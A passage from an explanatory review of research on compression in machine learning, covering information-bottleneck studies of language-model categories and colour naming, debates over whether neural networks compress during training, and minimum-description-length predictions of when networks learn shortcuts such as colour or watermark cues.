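Shani and colleagues also examined 57 checkpoints of one model, OLMo-7B, from training step 1,000 to step 557,000, by which point it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps and then improved slowly. During this slower phase, the layer that best matched the human categories moved from about the 29th to the 23rd. Other measures, including L, also changed quickly at first and then slowly.

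They interpret the second phase as a reorganization toward more efficient encodings. The early rise in AMI shows that the model acquires broad categories long before training ends. The later phase is harder to interpret, because many learning curves are steep at first and then flatten, and the move from one layer to another shows where the match is best, not how much information the model keeps. The results also come from a single training run and fluctuate a good deal between checkpoints. Whether networks compress their inputs as they train is a separate question that requires a direct measure of the information they keep.

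### Colour names from 39 language models

Imel and Zaslavsky avoided the problem of the model's own vector space by asking models to name colours and judging the answers with the IB colour model. They tested 39 models from six families. They gave each model the 330 colour chips of the World Color Survey one at a time and had it choose from 14 English colour terms. The prompts specified each colour by its red, green and blue (RGB) values, and some models also received the colours as images.

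Many models had simpler naming systems than English, and some smaller or less refined models produced no coherent categories at all. Larger models did better, as did models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). Gemini 2.0 and the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters came close to the naming of American English speakers, though no model matched it perfectly. Llama 3.3 did not come close, even though it has 70 billion parameters and instruction tuning. One version of Olmo 2 had categories that looked more like those of Mayoruna, one of the languages in the survey, than those of English.

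Showing the colours as images helped smaller models but not larger ones. Changing the numerical format had a bigger effect. When Imel and Zaslavsky gave the four best models coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space that tracks human perception, instead of RGB codes, the models' naming became much noisier and less like English. The colours were the same, so these models' colour categories depend partly on a familiar format. RGB codes appear often in online text, and CIELAB coordinates presumably much less often.

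A model could produce English colour names by imitating its training text. To look for a more general tendency, Imel and Zaslavsky ran chains like those in the human experiment by Xu and colleagues. The prompt listed number triples, each with an invented label such as "Tovo" or "Feglu", and did not mention colour. The model then labelled all 330 chips, and a random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation, for up to 13 generations. The model learned only from the examples in the prompt, and its parameters never changed. Each prompt contained six examples per word, for vocabularies of two to six words or 14 words.

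In such chains, a learner with only a few examples has to fill the gaps with its own expectations, and over many generations these expectations replace whatever random pattern the chain started with. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if ideal Bayesian learners share the same prior beliefs about which languages are likely, the languages that appear in the long run follow those beliefs. Language models need not behave like ideal Bayesian learners, so the theorem applies to them only loosely.

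Imel and Zaslavsky ran the chains on the four large models that had done well with English. All four moved close to the IB limit within about four generations, roughly as fast as the human chains. Gemini's final systems covered about the same range of complexity as human languages, while those of Gemma, Llama and Qwen stayed at the simple end. In many chains from all four models, the systems first became more complex as they approached the limit, then became simpler while staying close to it.

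Being close to the limit means little for a very simple system. A language with one word for everything lies exactly on the limit, because its complexity and accuracy are both zero. Of 20 additional chains with four smaller models, 19 ended with a single word and one ended with two. Those 19 would be perfect if judged by efficiency alone. Imel and Zaslavsky therefore also measured how similar each system was to human languages and to its nearest ideal system, and both similarities increased over the generations.

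They also shifted each final system around the colour wheel, which made Gemini's systems significantly less efficient and less like human languages. The results for the other three models were less conclusive. They then replaced the language model with a simple program that gives each chip the label of the nearest example in RGB space. With 14 words, Gemini did better than this program on efficiency and on both kinds of similarity, while the other models' systems were less similar to human languages than the program's. The 14-word condition was demanding, though. When the researchers tested whether each model could repeat the labels of the examples in its prompt, all four generally got about 80% or more right with smaller vocabularies, but with 14 words only Gemini reached that level, and only occasionally.

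The strongest evidence for a human-like tendency therefore comes from one model, whose developers have not disclosed its size. The results also depend partly on the prompts, which included the model's ten most recent answers as a rough imitation of short-term memory. Without these answers, chains collapsed to very simple systems more often, even with Gemini.

It is also unclear whether Gemini learned without help from English. The invented labels rule out direct copying, but a model could still recognize the triples as colours and group them as it has learned to group colours. An extra experiment makes this more plausible. It used 64 circles, which combined eight radii with eight angles of a line inside the circle, and Gemini struggled when it received them as pairs of numbers. Imel and Zaslavsky suggest that, unlike colour codes, such pairs probably have no associations in online text with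 features that people can see. If so, what models have learned about colour codes from text may also have helped with the invented colour words. The human participants had the same advantage from their own language.

When Gemini received images of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations and used both radius and angle. This suggests that the tendency toward regular categories extends beyond colour, although Imel and Zaslavsky did not test whether these categories were efficient in the IB sense.

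### Why one paper finds people inefficient and the other near-optimal

| | Shani and colleagues | Imel and Zaslavsky |
|---|---|---|
| What the categories divide | 1,049 items such as robins and chairs | 330 colours |
| What they should preserve | An item's position in the model's vector space | The colour the speaker has in mind |
| Source of the distances | The model's own vectors | Human colour perception |
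| Measure of loss | Squared distance from the centre of the group | Difference between what the speaker meant and what the listener understood |
| Membership | All or nothing | Can be graded |
| Weight of each item | Equal | Estimated need to talk about it |
| Standard of comparison | Clusters that k-means finds in the same vectors | The best possible naming system |
| Verdict on human categories | Less efficient than the model's clusters | Close to the limit |

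Shani and colleagues show that human categories are not the tightest groups in a model's vector space. The colour research shows that human colour words convey nearly as much about perceived colours as their complexity allows. These findings are compatible because a category can have both properties.

The difference in domain is unlikely to be the whole explanation, although colour is simpler than birds or furniture. Imel and Zaslavsky cite IB studies that also found near-optimal names for household objects, which are much closer to the items that Shani and colleagues used. The space in which the categories are scored probably matters more, though neither team tested this. Human colour words might well look inefficient if they were scored by their spread in a language model's vectors, especially in a model with poor colour categories. The categories from the 1970s might also look efficient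 in a space based on human judgements of similarity.

Ideal IB systems can have graded categories, so typicality would not be a sign of inefficiency by that standard, and a model that lacks it has not necessarily compressed any better. Shani and colleagues, by contrast, regard graded categories as part of the richness that people keep even though it makes their categories less efficient.

A claim that language models are efficient means little without a specified target. *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* uses upcoming text as the target and reports that pre-training brings models close to the information bottleneck (IB) limit for predicting it. A representation that is ideal for predicting text could still be poor for identifying which colour a speaker meant or judging whether a bat is a bird.

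### What is true of a kind and what is merely common

Categories also affect what people expect of their members. People accept both "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers" as generally true, but they treat only having wings as part of being an airplane. Prasada and colleagues call the first kind of property *principled* and the second *statistical*. Because the two sentences have the same grammatical form, some researchers have argued that nobody could learn the distinction from associations between words, and that people must already have it before they learn language.

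Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan tested this argument with 208 such sentences in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction from the Statistics of Language* (2024). They first asked 84 people to rate how true each sentence was, from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). The participants also rated versions that gave the kind as the reason, such as "Because they are airplanes, airplanes have wings." This change lowered the rating for wings only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered the rating for passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. People also judged how common each property was. Principled properties tend to be more common, so a system that tracked only frequency would appear to draw the distinction. The important test therefore controls for frequency. The distinction in the human ratings was almost as strong after this control.

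Six older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, failed this test. Hu and colleagues measured how similar each model's vector for a thing was to its vector for the property. Similarity was higher for principled properties than for statistical ones, but the difference largely disappeared after controlling for how common the properties were.

For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Hu and colleagues instead used the same rating task as for the human participants, averaging 15 answers per sentence. After the control for frequency, GPT-3.5's ratings only just separated principled from statistical properties (t = 2.05, p = 0.04), whereas GPT-4's did so clearly (t = 5.18). The researchers also measured the difference between the principled and statistical sentences about each thing, and correlated the models' differences with people's. The correlations were between 0.21 and 0.28 for the BERT-type models, 0.49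 for GPT-3.5 and 0.61 for GPT-4.

This distinction matters for shortcuts because a statistical property can be a very good cue in the training distribution. If most dogs in the training photographs wear collars, a classifier could learn to recognize dogs by their collars and then miss strays. A learner that represents only how often dogs and collars occur together has no basis for treating collars as less essential to dogs than barking. GPT-4's ratings suggest that a language model can learn more than these frequencies, at least well enough to answer questions about the distinction.

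Hu and colleagues used vectors for the six older models and direct questions for the two newer ones, so some of the improvement between the older and newer models may come from the change in method. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more convincing, since both received the same questions. The choice of method may also affect the typicality results of Shani and colleagues, who compared vectors and did not ask the models which birds are most typical. A model might answer that question correctly even if the direction of its vector for "robin" reveals little about how typical robins are.

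Hu and colleagues conclude that it is possible in principle to learn the distinction from language alone. GPT-4's success is strong evidence against the claim that a system trained on associations could never represent it. It is weaker evidence about where this ability comes from, because GPT-4 was also fine-tuned to answer questions and its training data are not public. Hu and colleagues say that nobody knows what allows GPT-4 to succeed, and they think people are unlikely to learn the distinction in the same way. Their test also measured only ratings, so it does not show whether GPT-4 would rely on the principled property when the usual correlation fails, for example when judging whether an unfamiliar animal with a collar is a dog.

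## Whether neural networks compress their inputs as they learn

The Information Bottleneck (IB) is also the basis of a theory of why neural networks generalize, or do well on inputs outside the training set. According to this theory, a network first fits its training labels and then spends most of its training discarding details of the input, which makes it generalize. If so, ordinary training by itself would produce something like abstraction. Researchers soon raised objections to the theory, many of them about how to measure the information in a layer.

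### The two proposed phases

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, proposed treating each layer T of a network as an IB representation. A layer is then described by how much information it keeps about the input X, written I(X;T), and about the label Y, written I(T;Y). Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one loses.

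Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument for compression starts from the limited size of any training set. If a representation can take K different values, the information it holds about the label, as estimated from n examples, can exceed the true amount by a margin proportional to K/√n. K is roughly 2 to the power I(X;T), the number of bits the representation T holds about the input X, so each extra bit doubles the margin, and it takes four times as many examples to compensate. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization". However, the margin is a worst case. This particular guarantee requires compression, but a network could still generalize without it for some other reason.

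In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) then looked for compression in small networks trained on an artificial task. Each input is 12 binary digits that represent points on a sphere, so there are 4,096 possible inputs. The label is 0 or 1 and depends only on features that stay the same when the sphere rotates. Grouping the inputs that differ only by a rotation gives 64 groups, so a network needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information to predict the label.

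Each unit in these networks computes its output by applying an *activation function*, tanh, to its total input. Tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with its bin. They calculated the mutual information from the combinations of bins that the 4,096 inputs produced, and repeated the process for 50 networks with different starting weights.

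For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the thousands of epochs that followed, they lost information about the input. During this second phase, information about the label mostly kept rising when the networks trained on 85% of the possible inputs, but fell when they trained on only 5%. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed most of the overfitting in the 5% case to compression. Even in the original experiments, compression helped only when there was enough training data to distinguish irrelevant details from relevant ones.

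Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to the randomness of training. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, computes each adjustment to the weights from a random batch of examples. At first, the adjustments from different batches pointed in largely the same direction. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches dominated, and the weights began to drift almost at random among values that fit the training data. They argued that this drift leads to weights that keep less information about the input. They found the same change in the adjustments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, but did not measure the information in the layers for that dataset.

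### What the binned estimates measured

These networks are deterministic, and tanh never gives the same output for two different numbers. Different inputs therefore remain different at every layer, except for a few special settings of the weights. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;T) is 12 bits before, during and after training. If the inputs vary continuously, it is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that any fall in the measured information must come from how it was estimated.

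Suppose a single tanh unit receives four equally likely inputs, and its outputs move toward the ends of the range during training.

| Stage | Outputs for the four inputs | True information | Estimate with 30 bins | Estimate with bins of width 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Late | −0.999, −0.998, 0.998, 0.999 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

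The unit seems to lose a bit only because the 30 bins are too wide to separate its late outputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the estimates for the 2017 network with smaller and smaller bins, the curves converged to the constant 12 bits. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review by Geiger, shows that if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most inputs fall into one bin and the estimated information about both the input and the label drops close to zero.

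In the example, though, a later layer would have to amplify differences of 0.001 to use them. Goldfeld and colleagues accounted for this by adding a little random noise to every hidden unit, which makes very similar outputs hard to tell apart. The mutual information is then finite and depends on the weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely affected a network trained on MNIST, which made 51 errors on 10,000 images compared with about 50 without noise. A standard deviation of 0.5 raised the number to about 2,200.

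With added noise, the 2017 network did compress its inputs. The information in a layer rose while the representations spread out, then fell when those of inputs with the same label began to cluster. Goldfeld and colleagues also trained a single noisy unit to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. Its information about the input first rose, then fell in two steps as the outputs for the first three inputs merged. With more noise, those three outputs were indistinguishable from the start, so the information only rose. The noise level, like the choice of bins, can therefore determine whether a compression phase appears.

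Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned estimates measured clustering. Clustering is a real change in the network, and it is close to what we want from an abstraction because it brings together different inputs that share a label. But the number of bits it removes depends on the resolution the researcher chooses.

Binned estimates can also miss clustering in larger networks. With only two bins per unit, nearly all of the 10,000 MNIST images had their own combination of bins at every layer throughout training, because even a layer of 128 units has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. Yet in the last two layers, images of the same digit had moved closer together relative to images of different digits.

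### Whether networks need to compress to generalize

Saxe and colleagues challenged the theory with networks that use ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Tanh outputs pile up near −1 and 1 as the weights grow, whereas ReLU outputs have no upper limit. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) reports that Saxe and colleagues found no compression in ReLU networks with binned estimates, although the weight updates still went from consistent to noisy. This counts against the proposed mechanism, because the random drift occurred without the compression it was supposed to cause.

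Later studies found no simple rule linking compression to the activation function. Goldfeld and colleagues built a small network that compressed even though its activation function, leaky ReLU, has no upper or lower limit. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapts the bins to the distribution of a layer's outputs at each stage of training, and finds that fixed bins underestimate compression in ReLU networks. With adaptive bins, whether a ReLU network compresses depends on its starting weights. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* replaces bins with models trained to decode the representations, and argues that modern image networks compress.

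In *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Lorenzen and colleagues calculated mutual information exactly instead of estimating it. They used quantized networks, whose units can take only a limited number of values, so the exact result is not trivial. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) reports that the group found consistent compression only in the output layer. Shwartz-Ziv, who helped develop the original theory, and LeCun describe the results for networks trained on labels as inconsistent.

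The evidence that networks can generalize without compression is clearer. Saxe and colleagues gave the example of a deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the noisy 2017 network with a constraint on its weights that kept most units away from the ends of the tanh range. Compression almost disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, up from 97%. That difference is small and the task is artificial, but the change is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the unconstrained network, test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing.

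Invertible networks are a stronger counterexample. Their design guarantees that the input can be reconstructed from the hidden layers, so those layers cannot lose information. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications to Deep Learning* (Alomrani, 2021) notes that such networks matched the best results of the time on real-world benchmarks. The predicted label still omits almost everything about the input, so these networks do discard irrelevant details, but they can do so as late as the last step.

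Compression may still help some networks. In his thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv continues to defend the two phases. He also studied infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which many of these quantities have exact formulas, and found that compressing the input contributed to generalization. That result is compatible with the counterexamples if the claim is only that compression can help, not that it is necessary.

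### When there is nothing to trade

A further objection applies even if researchers can measure mutual information perfectly. In most classification datasets, each input has exactly one correct label. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that the trade-off between complexity and accuracy largely disappears in this case.

A representation that keeps only the correct label holds all the information about the label and no other information about the input. Under the IB objective used with colour names, this representation is optimal at every β above 1, and at exactly 1 it ties with many less informative ones. Raising β therefore does not produce finer and finer categories here, although it does for colours, where the meanings overlap.

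Optimal representations can also be useless. Suppose a system labels a random half of the bird photographs correctly and labels the rest "land bird". All the information it holds is about the label, so no representation of the same complexity is more accurate. It is therefore optimal in the IB sense, but it contains no concept that would help with a new photograph.

The layers of an accurate network cannot trade prediction for compression either. If the network makes very few errors, every layer must hold nearly all the information about the label, so the layers can differ only in what other information they keep. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby made their labels slightly random, but the input still provided about 0.99 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the same problems arise approximately when the input almost determines the label.

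### Compression in language models

Text leaves more room for a trade-off, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for the two phases in language models. Binning every unit would take far too much memory, so they used a soft-entropy estimator that Conklin had described earlier.

The estimator first scales each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then compares the vector with 100 random reference directions and divides a total weight of 1 among them, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging these weights over all the vectors in a layer gives a probability distribution, whose entropy is high if the vectors point in many different directions. The researchers average this entropy over the layers and divide it by its maximum, log 100.

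To estimate how much information the vectors hold about the current token, they also calculate the entropy of each token's vectors separately. If the vectors for "robin" all point one way and those for "chair" another, the entropy within each group is much lower than the overall entropy. The estimated mutual information is the overall entropy minus the average entropy within the groups.

Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current token and Y all the text after it. But most long passages occur only once, which would leave nothing to average over, so Conklin and colleagues *back off* to short sequences. At the token level, X is the current token. At the bigram, trigram and quadgram levels, X also includes the previous one, two or three tokens. At each level, Y is the same number of tokens from the text that follows.

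Their main example is OLMo2, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Using 10,000 samples of web text, Conklin and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version first gained information about the following text, then slowly lost information about the input. The switch between phases came as next-token loss began to level off. At the token level, the model lost information about the input but kept information about the following text. With longer sequences it lost some of both, perhaps because the text before and after any point is so similar in kind. The two phases also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100 and with two other sets of text.

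The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter version completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the theoretical limit. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of parameters to compress data of a given complexity.

Their results for another family, Pythia, show that the amount of training matters too. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. Both had processed about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so the larger Pythia model may not have trained for long enough to reach the second phase.

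These estimates face the same difficulty as the earlier ones. The reference directions act as bins, so the fall during the second phase shows only that the vectors' directions depend less on the input at a particular resolution. Finer differences could still identify the token. The highest token-level complexity among the finished models is 0.15 of the maximum, or about 1 bit, which is far too little to pick one token out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Conklin and colleagues claim only that their estimates are comparable across models and checkpoints, not that they measure the true entropy of the representations.

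### How close the models are to the limit

Conklin and colleagues report that models from several families end up near the information bottleneck (IB) limit. The true limit is too hard to compute for large vocabularies, so they use the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) instead, where X is the input, Y is the following text and Z is the representation. On this line, all the information in Z about the input is also information about the following text. They measure how close a model is to optimal by the ratio I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which is 1 on the line.

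Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true IB limit can lie below this line. In the earlier example with four shades, a separate word for each meaning had a complexity of 2 bits and an accuracy of 1.19 bits, so its ratio is only 0.59, yet no simpler system is equally accurate. Kolchinsky and colleagues showed that the line and the true limit coincide when X determines Y, but preceding text does not determine what follows. A model close to the line must also be close to the true limit, but a model further from the line may still be optimal. Ranking models by the ratio is therefore different from ranking them by their distance from the true limit.

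The line is also not a strict limit when X is only the current token, because the vector depends on earlier tokens too, and these can help predict the next one. A vector that recorded only the model's guess at the next token could hold more information about that token than about the current one. Some of the quadgram estimates cross the line, although Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data.

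### The correlations with benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues compared their estimates for 47 models with each model's average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. They also measured *preference information*, which is how much information a model's vectors carry about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average score. The first three rows use token-level estimates.

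| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Accuracy, I(Y;Z), which Conklin and colleagues call expressivity | 0.08 |
| Ratio of accuracy to complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The correlation for optimal compression is thus 0.52. The higher figure, 0.76, is for the presence of information about which answers people prefer. This information is closely related to what the benchmarks test, because the preference data sometimes favour an answer for being more correct. A model that represents the difference between good and bad answers would probably do well on benchmarks however much it compressed.

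The two measures also differ in which benchmarks they predict. The ratio was related to scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Its correlation with scores on following instructions was only 0.07, compared with 0.39 for preference information.

Shani and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between compression and benchmark scores. Their measure depends only on how a model's vectors cluster, while Conklin and colleagues measure what the vectors reveal about the surrounding text, so a model could do well on one measure and poorly on the other.

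The two results may be statistically compatible. Shani and colleagues found a weak correlation in the same direction as the 0.52, since a lower score on their measure means better compression, and their sample of 13 models is too small to rule out a correlation of that size. For the 47 models, the plausible range for the correlation is roughly 0.27 to 0.70, and somewhat wider in practice because models from the same family are not independent. Conklin and colleagues have better evidence that some link exists, but they compared existing models and did not vary compression while holding everything else fixed, so better training could have improved both the ratio and the scores.

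### Which details disappear

A fall in I(X;Z) means that the representation distinguishes less sharply between inputs, but we can't tell from it which distinctions have weakened. A language model might represent "puppy" and "dog" more similarly, which is often useful. It might also blur a distinction that rarely helps predict web text but is essential for some other task. The bird photographs without mismatches are the extreme case, since keeping only the water and keeping only the bird give the same complexity and accuracy.

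Conklin and colleagues found some evidence that what a model represents can change without much change in how much it compresses. They compared models before and after post-training, which trains a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In the Llama family and Gemma 3, preference information increased while complexity changed very little, although earlier Gemma models showed no consistent increase in preference information.

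## When the shortest description is a shortcut

In the bird photographs without mismatches, a classifier that detects water and one that recognizes the bird differ in total description length only by the length of the model. The minimum description length (MDL) principle therefore favors the shorter model, even if that model detects water. The amount of data also affects which model has the shortest total description, and Marty and colleagues use this to predict when a network will rely on a shortcut.

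### How the best model changes with the amount of data

Suppose a model p takes L(p) bits to state. For N labelled examples from the training distribution, the expected total description length is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p)).

H is the average uncertainty about a label that remains once the input is known, and D(p) is the model's average number of excess bits per example (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). H is the same for every model, so the MDL choice is the model that minimizes

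L(p) + N × D(p).

This is a straight line that starts at L(p) and rises by D(p) with each example. A simple model s and a more complex but more accurate model c have the same total when

N = (L(c) − L(s)) / (D(s) − D(c)).

With fewer examples the simple model has the shorter description, and with more examples the complex one does.

The following invented example compares three models of the same data, which come from several *environments*. An environment is a set of conditions, and correlations that hold in one environment may fail in another. The robust rule uses a property that predicts the label in all of them. The third model also uses cues that help only in the training environments.

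| | Shortcut | Robust rule | Model that also uses environment-specific cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bits | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Excess bits per example | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total for 1,000 examples | **300** | 1,050 | 5,010 |
| Total for 6,000 examples | **1,300** | **1,300** | 5,060 |
| Total for 20,000 examples | 4,100 | **2,000** | 5,200 |
| Total for 100,000 examples | 20,100 | **6,000** | **6,000** |
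| Total for 1,000,000 examples | 200,100 | 51,000 | **15,000** |

The robust rule takes 900 more bits to describe than the shortcut but uses 0.15 fewer bits per example, so their total description lengths are equal at 6,000 examples. The third model takes another 4,000 bits to describe and uses another 0.04 fewer bits per example, so it matches the robust rule at 100,000 examples. The robust rule has the shortest total description only between 6,000 and 100,000 examples.

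This window can be much narrower or absent. If the third model took 1,500 bits to describe, it would overtake the robust rule at 12,500 examples. If it took 1,200 bits, the environment-specific cues would directly replace the shortcut as the best model after about 5,800 examples, and the robust rule would never have the shortest description.

More data can change which model has the shortest total description only if the models differ in accuracy on the training distribution. In the bird photographs without mismatches, both classifiers are equally accurate, so the one that takes fewer bits to state has the shorter total description however many photographs there are. When 5% of the backgrounds mismatch, the background classifier needs 0.29 bits per label in the simplified bird data, or about 1,400 bits for 4,795 photographs. A classifier that always gets the label right from the bird's body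 would have a shorter total description only if it took less than about 1,400 bits more to state.

### Measuring a model's length by how fast a network learns it

Counting parameters gives a poor estimate of L(p). At 32 bits per parameter, a network with a million parameters takes 32 million bits. Blier and Ollivier (2018) point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this is about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, without any model.

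*Prequential coding*, which never sends the parameters, gave much shorter descriptions. The sender and receiver both have the photographs, and they agree in advance on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes the first few labels by giving every class the same probability. Both then train the same network on those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They repeat this, retraining on all the labels sent so far, until the receiver has every label. By then the receiver can also reproduce the trained network.

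The total length is the network's loss on each label before it has trained on that label, added up over the dataset. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) describes this as the area under a learning curve. Some of these bits would be necessary even with the final network. Subtracting them leaves an estimate of the model bits:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [log₂ p_N(y_i|x_i) − log₂ p_i(y_i|x_i)],

where p_i is the network trained on the labels before label i, and p_N is the final network.

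Suppose a network needs 1 bit for each of the first 100 labels, 0.5 bits for each of the next 100, and 0.1 bits for each label after that. The model bits are 100 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.4 = 130. If the network needed ten times as many examples to go through the same stages, the model bits would be 1,300. A model is simple by this measure if a network learns it from few examples.

For CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier reduced the description of the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300, including the model, with a network that reached 93% test accuracy. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the description fell from 199,000 bits to 4,100. A network with many parameters can therefore have a short description. Memorizing random labels does not shorten their description, because training on the earlier labels does not help to predict the next, and the sender must use the full number of bits for each. When the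 final network has memorized them all, all those bits count as model bits, as they would for a stored list.

The estimate depends on the learner as well as on what it learns, so a poor training procedure can make a rule look more complex than it is. Large networks can overfit the first few examples and predict the next ones worse than chance. One of the CIFAR-10 networks was already beating chance on new blocks after 1,000 examples, but it needed 5,000 to make up for its early losses.

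Every bit in a prequential code encodes a label, so it is also not obvious that the leftover bits measure the model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that on average the leftover is at least as large as the description length of the trained parameters. This length is measured with a code that gives short descriptions to parameters that the training procedure often produces for the given inputs. The proof requires the network to fit its training labels well without memorizing them so completely that one could read them off the parameters.

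They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between the leftover bits and the gap between training and test performance. Their formal bound on test error is much less informative, because it includes the bits needed to state which examples belong to the training set. Those bits alone make the bound loose enough to allow a wrong answer on every test example. The correlation is better evidence that model bits matter for generalization, but the test photographs came from the training distribution, where a network that detects water would also do well.

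### Coloured digits and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks change rules at the dataset sizes that MDL predicts. The networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. Each image came from one of two artificial environments. In one, digits labelled "low" were green and those labelled "high" were red. In the other, the colours were reversed.

Some images also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 binary pixels down the right-hand edge. Each environment had its own set of patterns, so a network that memorized them could identify an image's environment and therefore what its colour meant.

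| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes of the two environments | 75% and 25% | 50% and 50% |
| Accuracy possible from colour alone | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy possible from the digit's shape | 100% | 85%, because 15% of the labels were flipped at random |
| Accuracy possible from watermark and colour together | No watermark | 100%, with 50 patterns per environment |

In scenario A, colour is an ordinary shortcut. It is easy to learn but leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label, while shape leaves none. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on shape when they had more.

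Scenario B reversed the relation between robustness and accuracy. Shape was still the robust feature, but because some labels were flipped, it left 0.61 bits of uncertainty about the label. Colour followed the flipped labels, so a network that used both colour and environment could predict the label even when it was flipped. But networks needed many examples to learn the watermarks. Reliance on shape peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, and networks trained on more data relied on the watermarks instead.

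Scenario B is the more serious problem for the idea that compression leads to concepts. More data improved the networks' predictions, but the improvement came from patterns that would be useless in a third environment. A developer who tested the networks on new images from the same two environments would see accuracy rise and choose the watermark model. The watermark rule was also the most complex of the candidates, so a shortcut need not be simple.

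Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data can therefore protect a robust rule. This would be risky without knowing which dataset sizes favor that rule. In the invented example, cutting the data from 200,000 examples to 50,000 would lead the model to learn the robust rule instead of the environment-specific cues, but cutting it to 5,000 would lead the model to learn the shortcut.

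To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data after shuffling every feature except one. They estimated the model bits from each learning curve and measured each network's bits per label on the original distribution. They also included networks from earlier points on the learning curve as candidates, since a network might use only the rough shape of a digit. They predicted a switch at the dataset size where the shortest total description changes from a candidate that uses one feature to a candidate that uses another.

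To find the actual switching points, they trained new networks with all the features present. They then shuffled one feature at a time across the test images, for example by giving each digit the colour of another image, and measured how far accuracy fell. A large fall means the network relies on that feature. They placed the switch where shuffling one feature began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other. As a further check, they used test sets in which only one feature correlated with the label.

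Across the settings, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976, and the points lay close to the line where the two are equal. When the colours were less reliable, networks abandoned colour earlier, and when the shapes were less reliable, they abandoned shape earlier. Adding watermark patterns should delay the move to watermarks, because it raises the model bits without changing the savings. (The text of the paper agrees, although a figure caption has the switch coming earlier.)

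These results are good evidence that learning curves for separate features can predict which feature a network will use when several are available, but weaker evidence that training minimizes a description length. Prequential coding defines a simple rule as one that the network learns from few examples, so the results also fit the more modest explanation that networks use whichever feature they can learn well enough from the data they have.

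The theory also simplifies the behaviour it describes. Its candidates use entirely separate features, so it predicts sudden switches, but the networks shifted gradually and probably combined features along the way. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, because estimating one learning curve requires training many networks from scratch. The researchers added the colours and watermarks to real digits and could shuffle them independently. Features in ordinary photographs overlap, and many predict the label only partly.

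Pretraining would change the description lengths. A network that has already learned about shapes from other images may need few further bits to learn the robust rule. If that number fell from 1,000 to 250 in the invented example, the robust rule would give a shorter total description than the shortcut after 1,000 examples instead of 6,000. Marty and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why pretraining helps, but they did not test it. Pretraining might also shorten the description of the environment-specific cues, in which case the robust rule would stop giving the shortest total description after fewer examples.

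### Earlier evidence of simplicity bias

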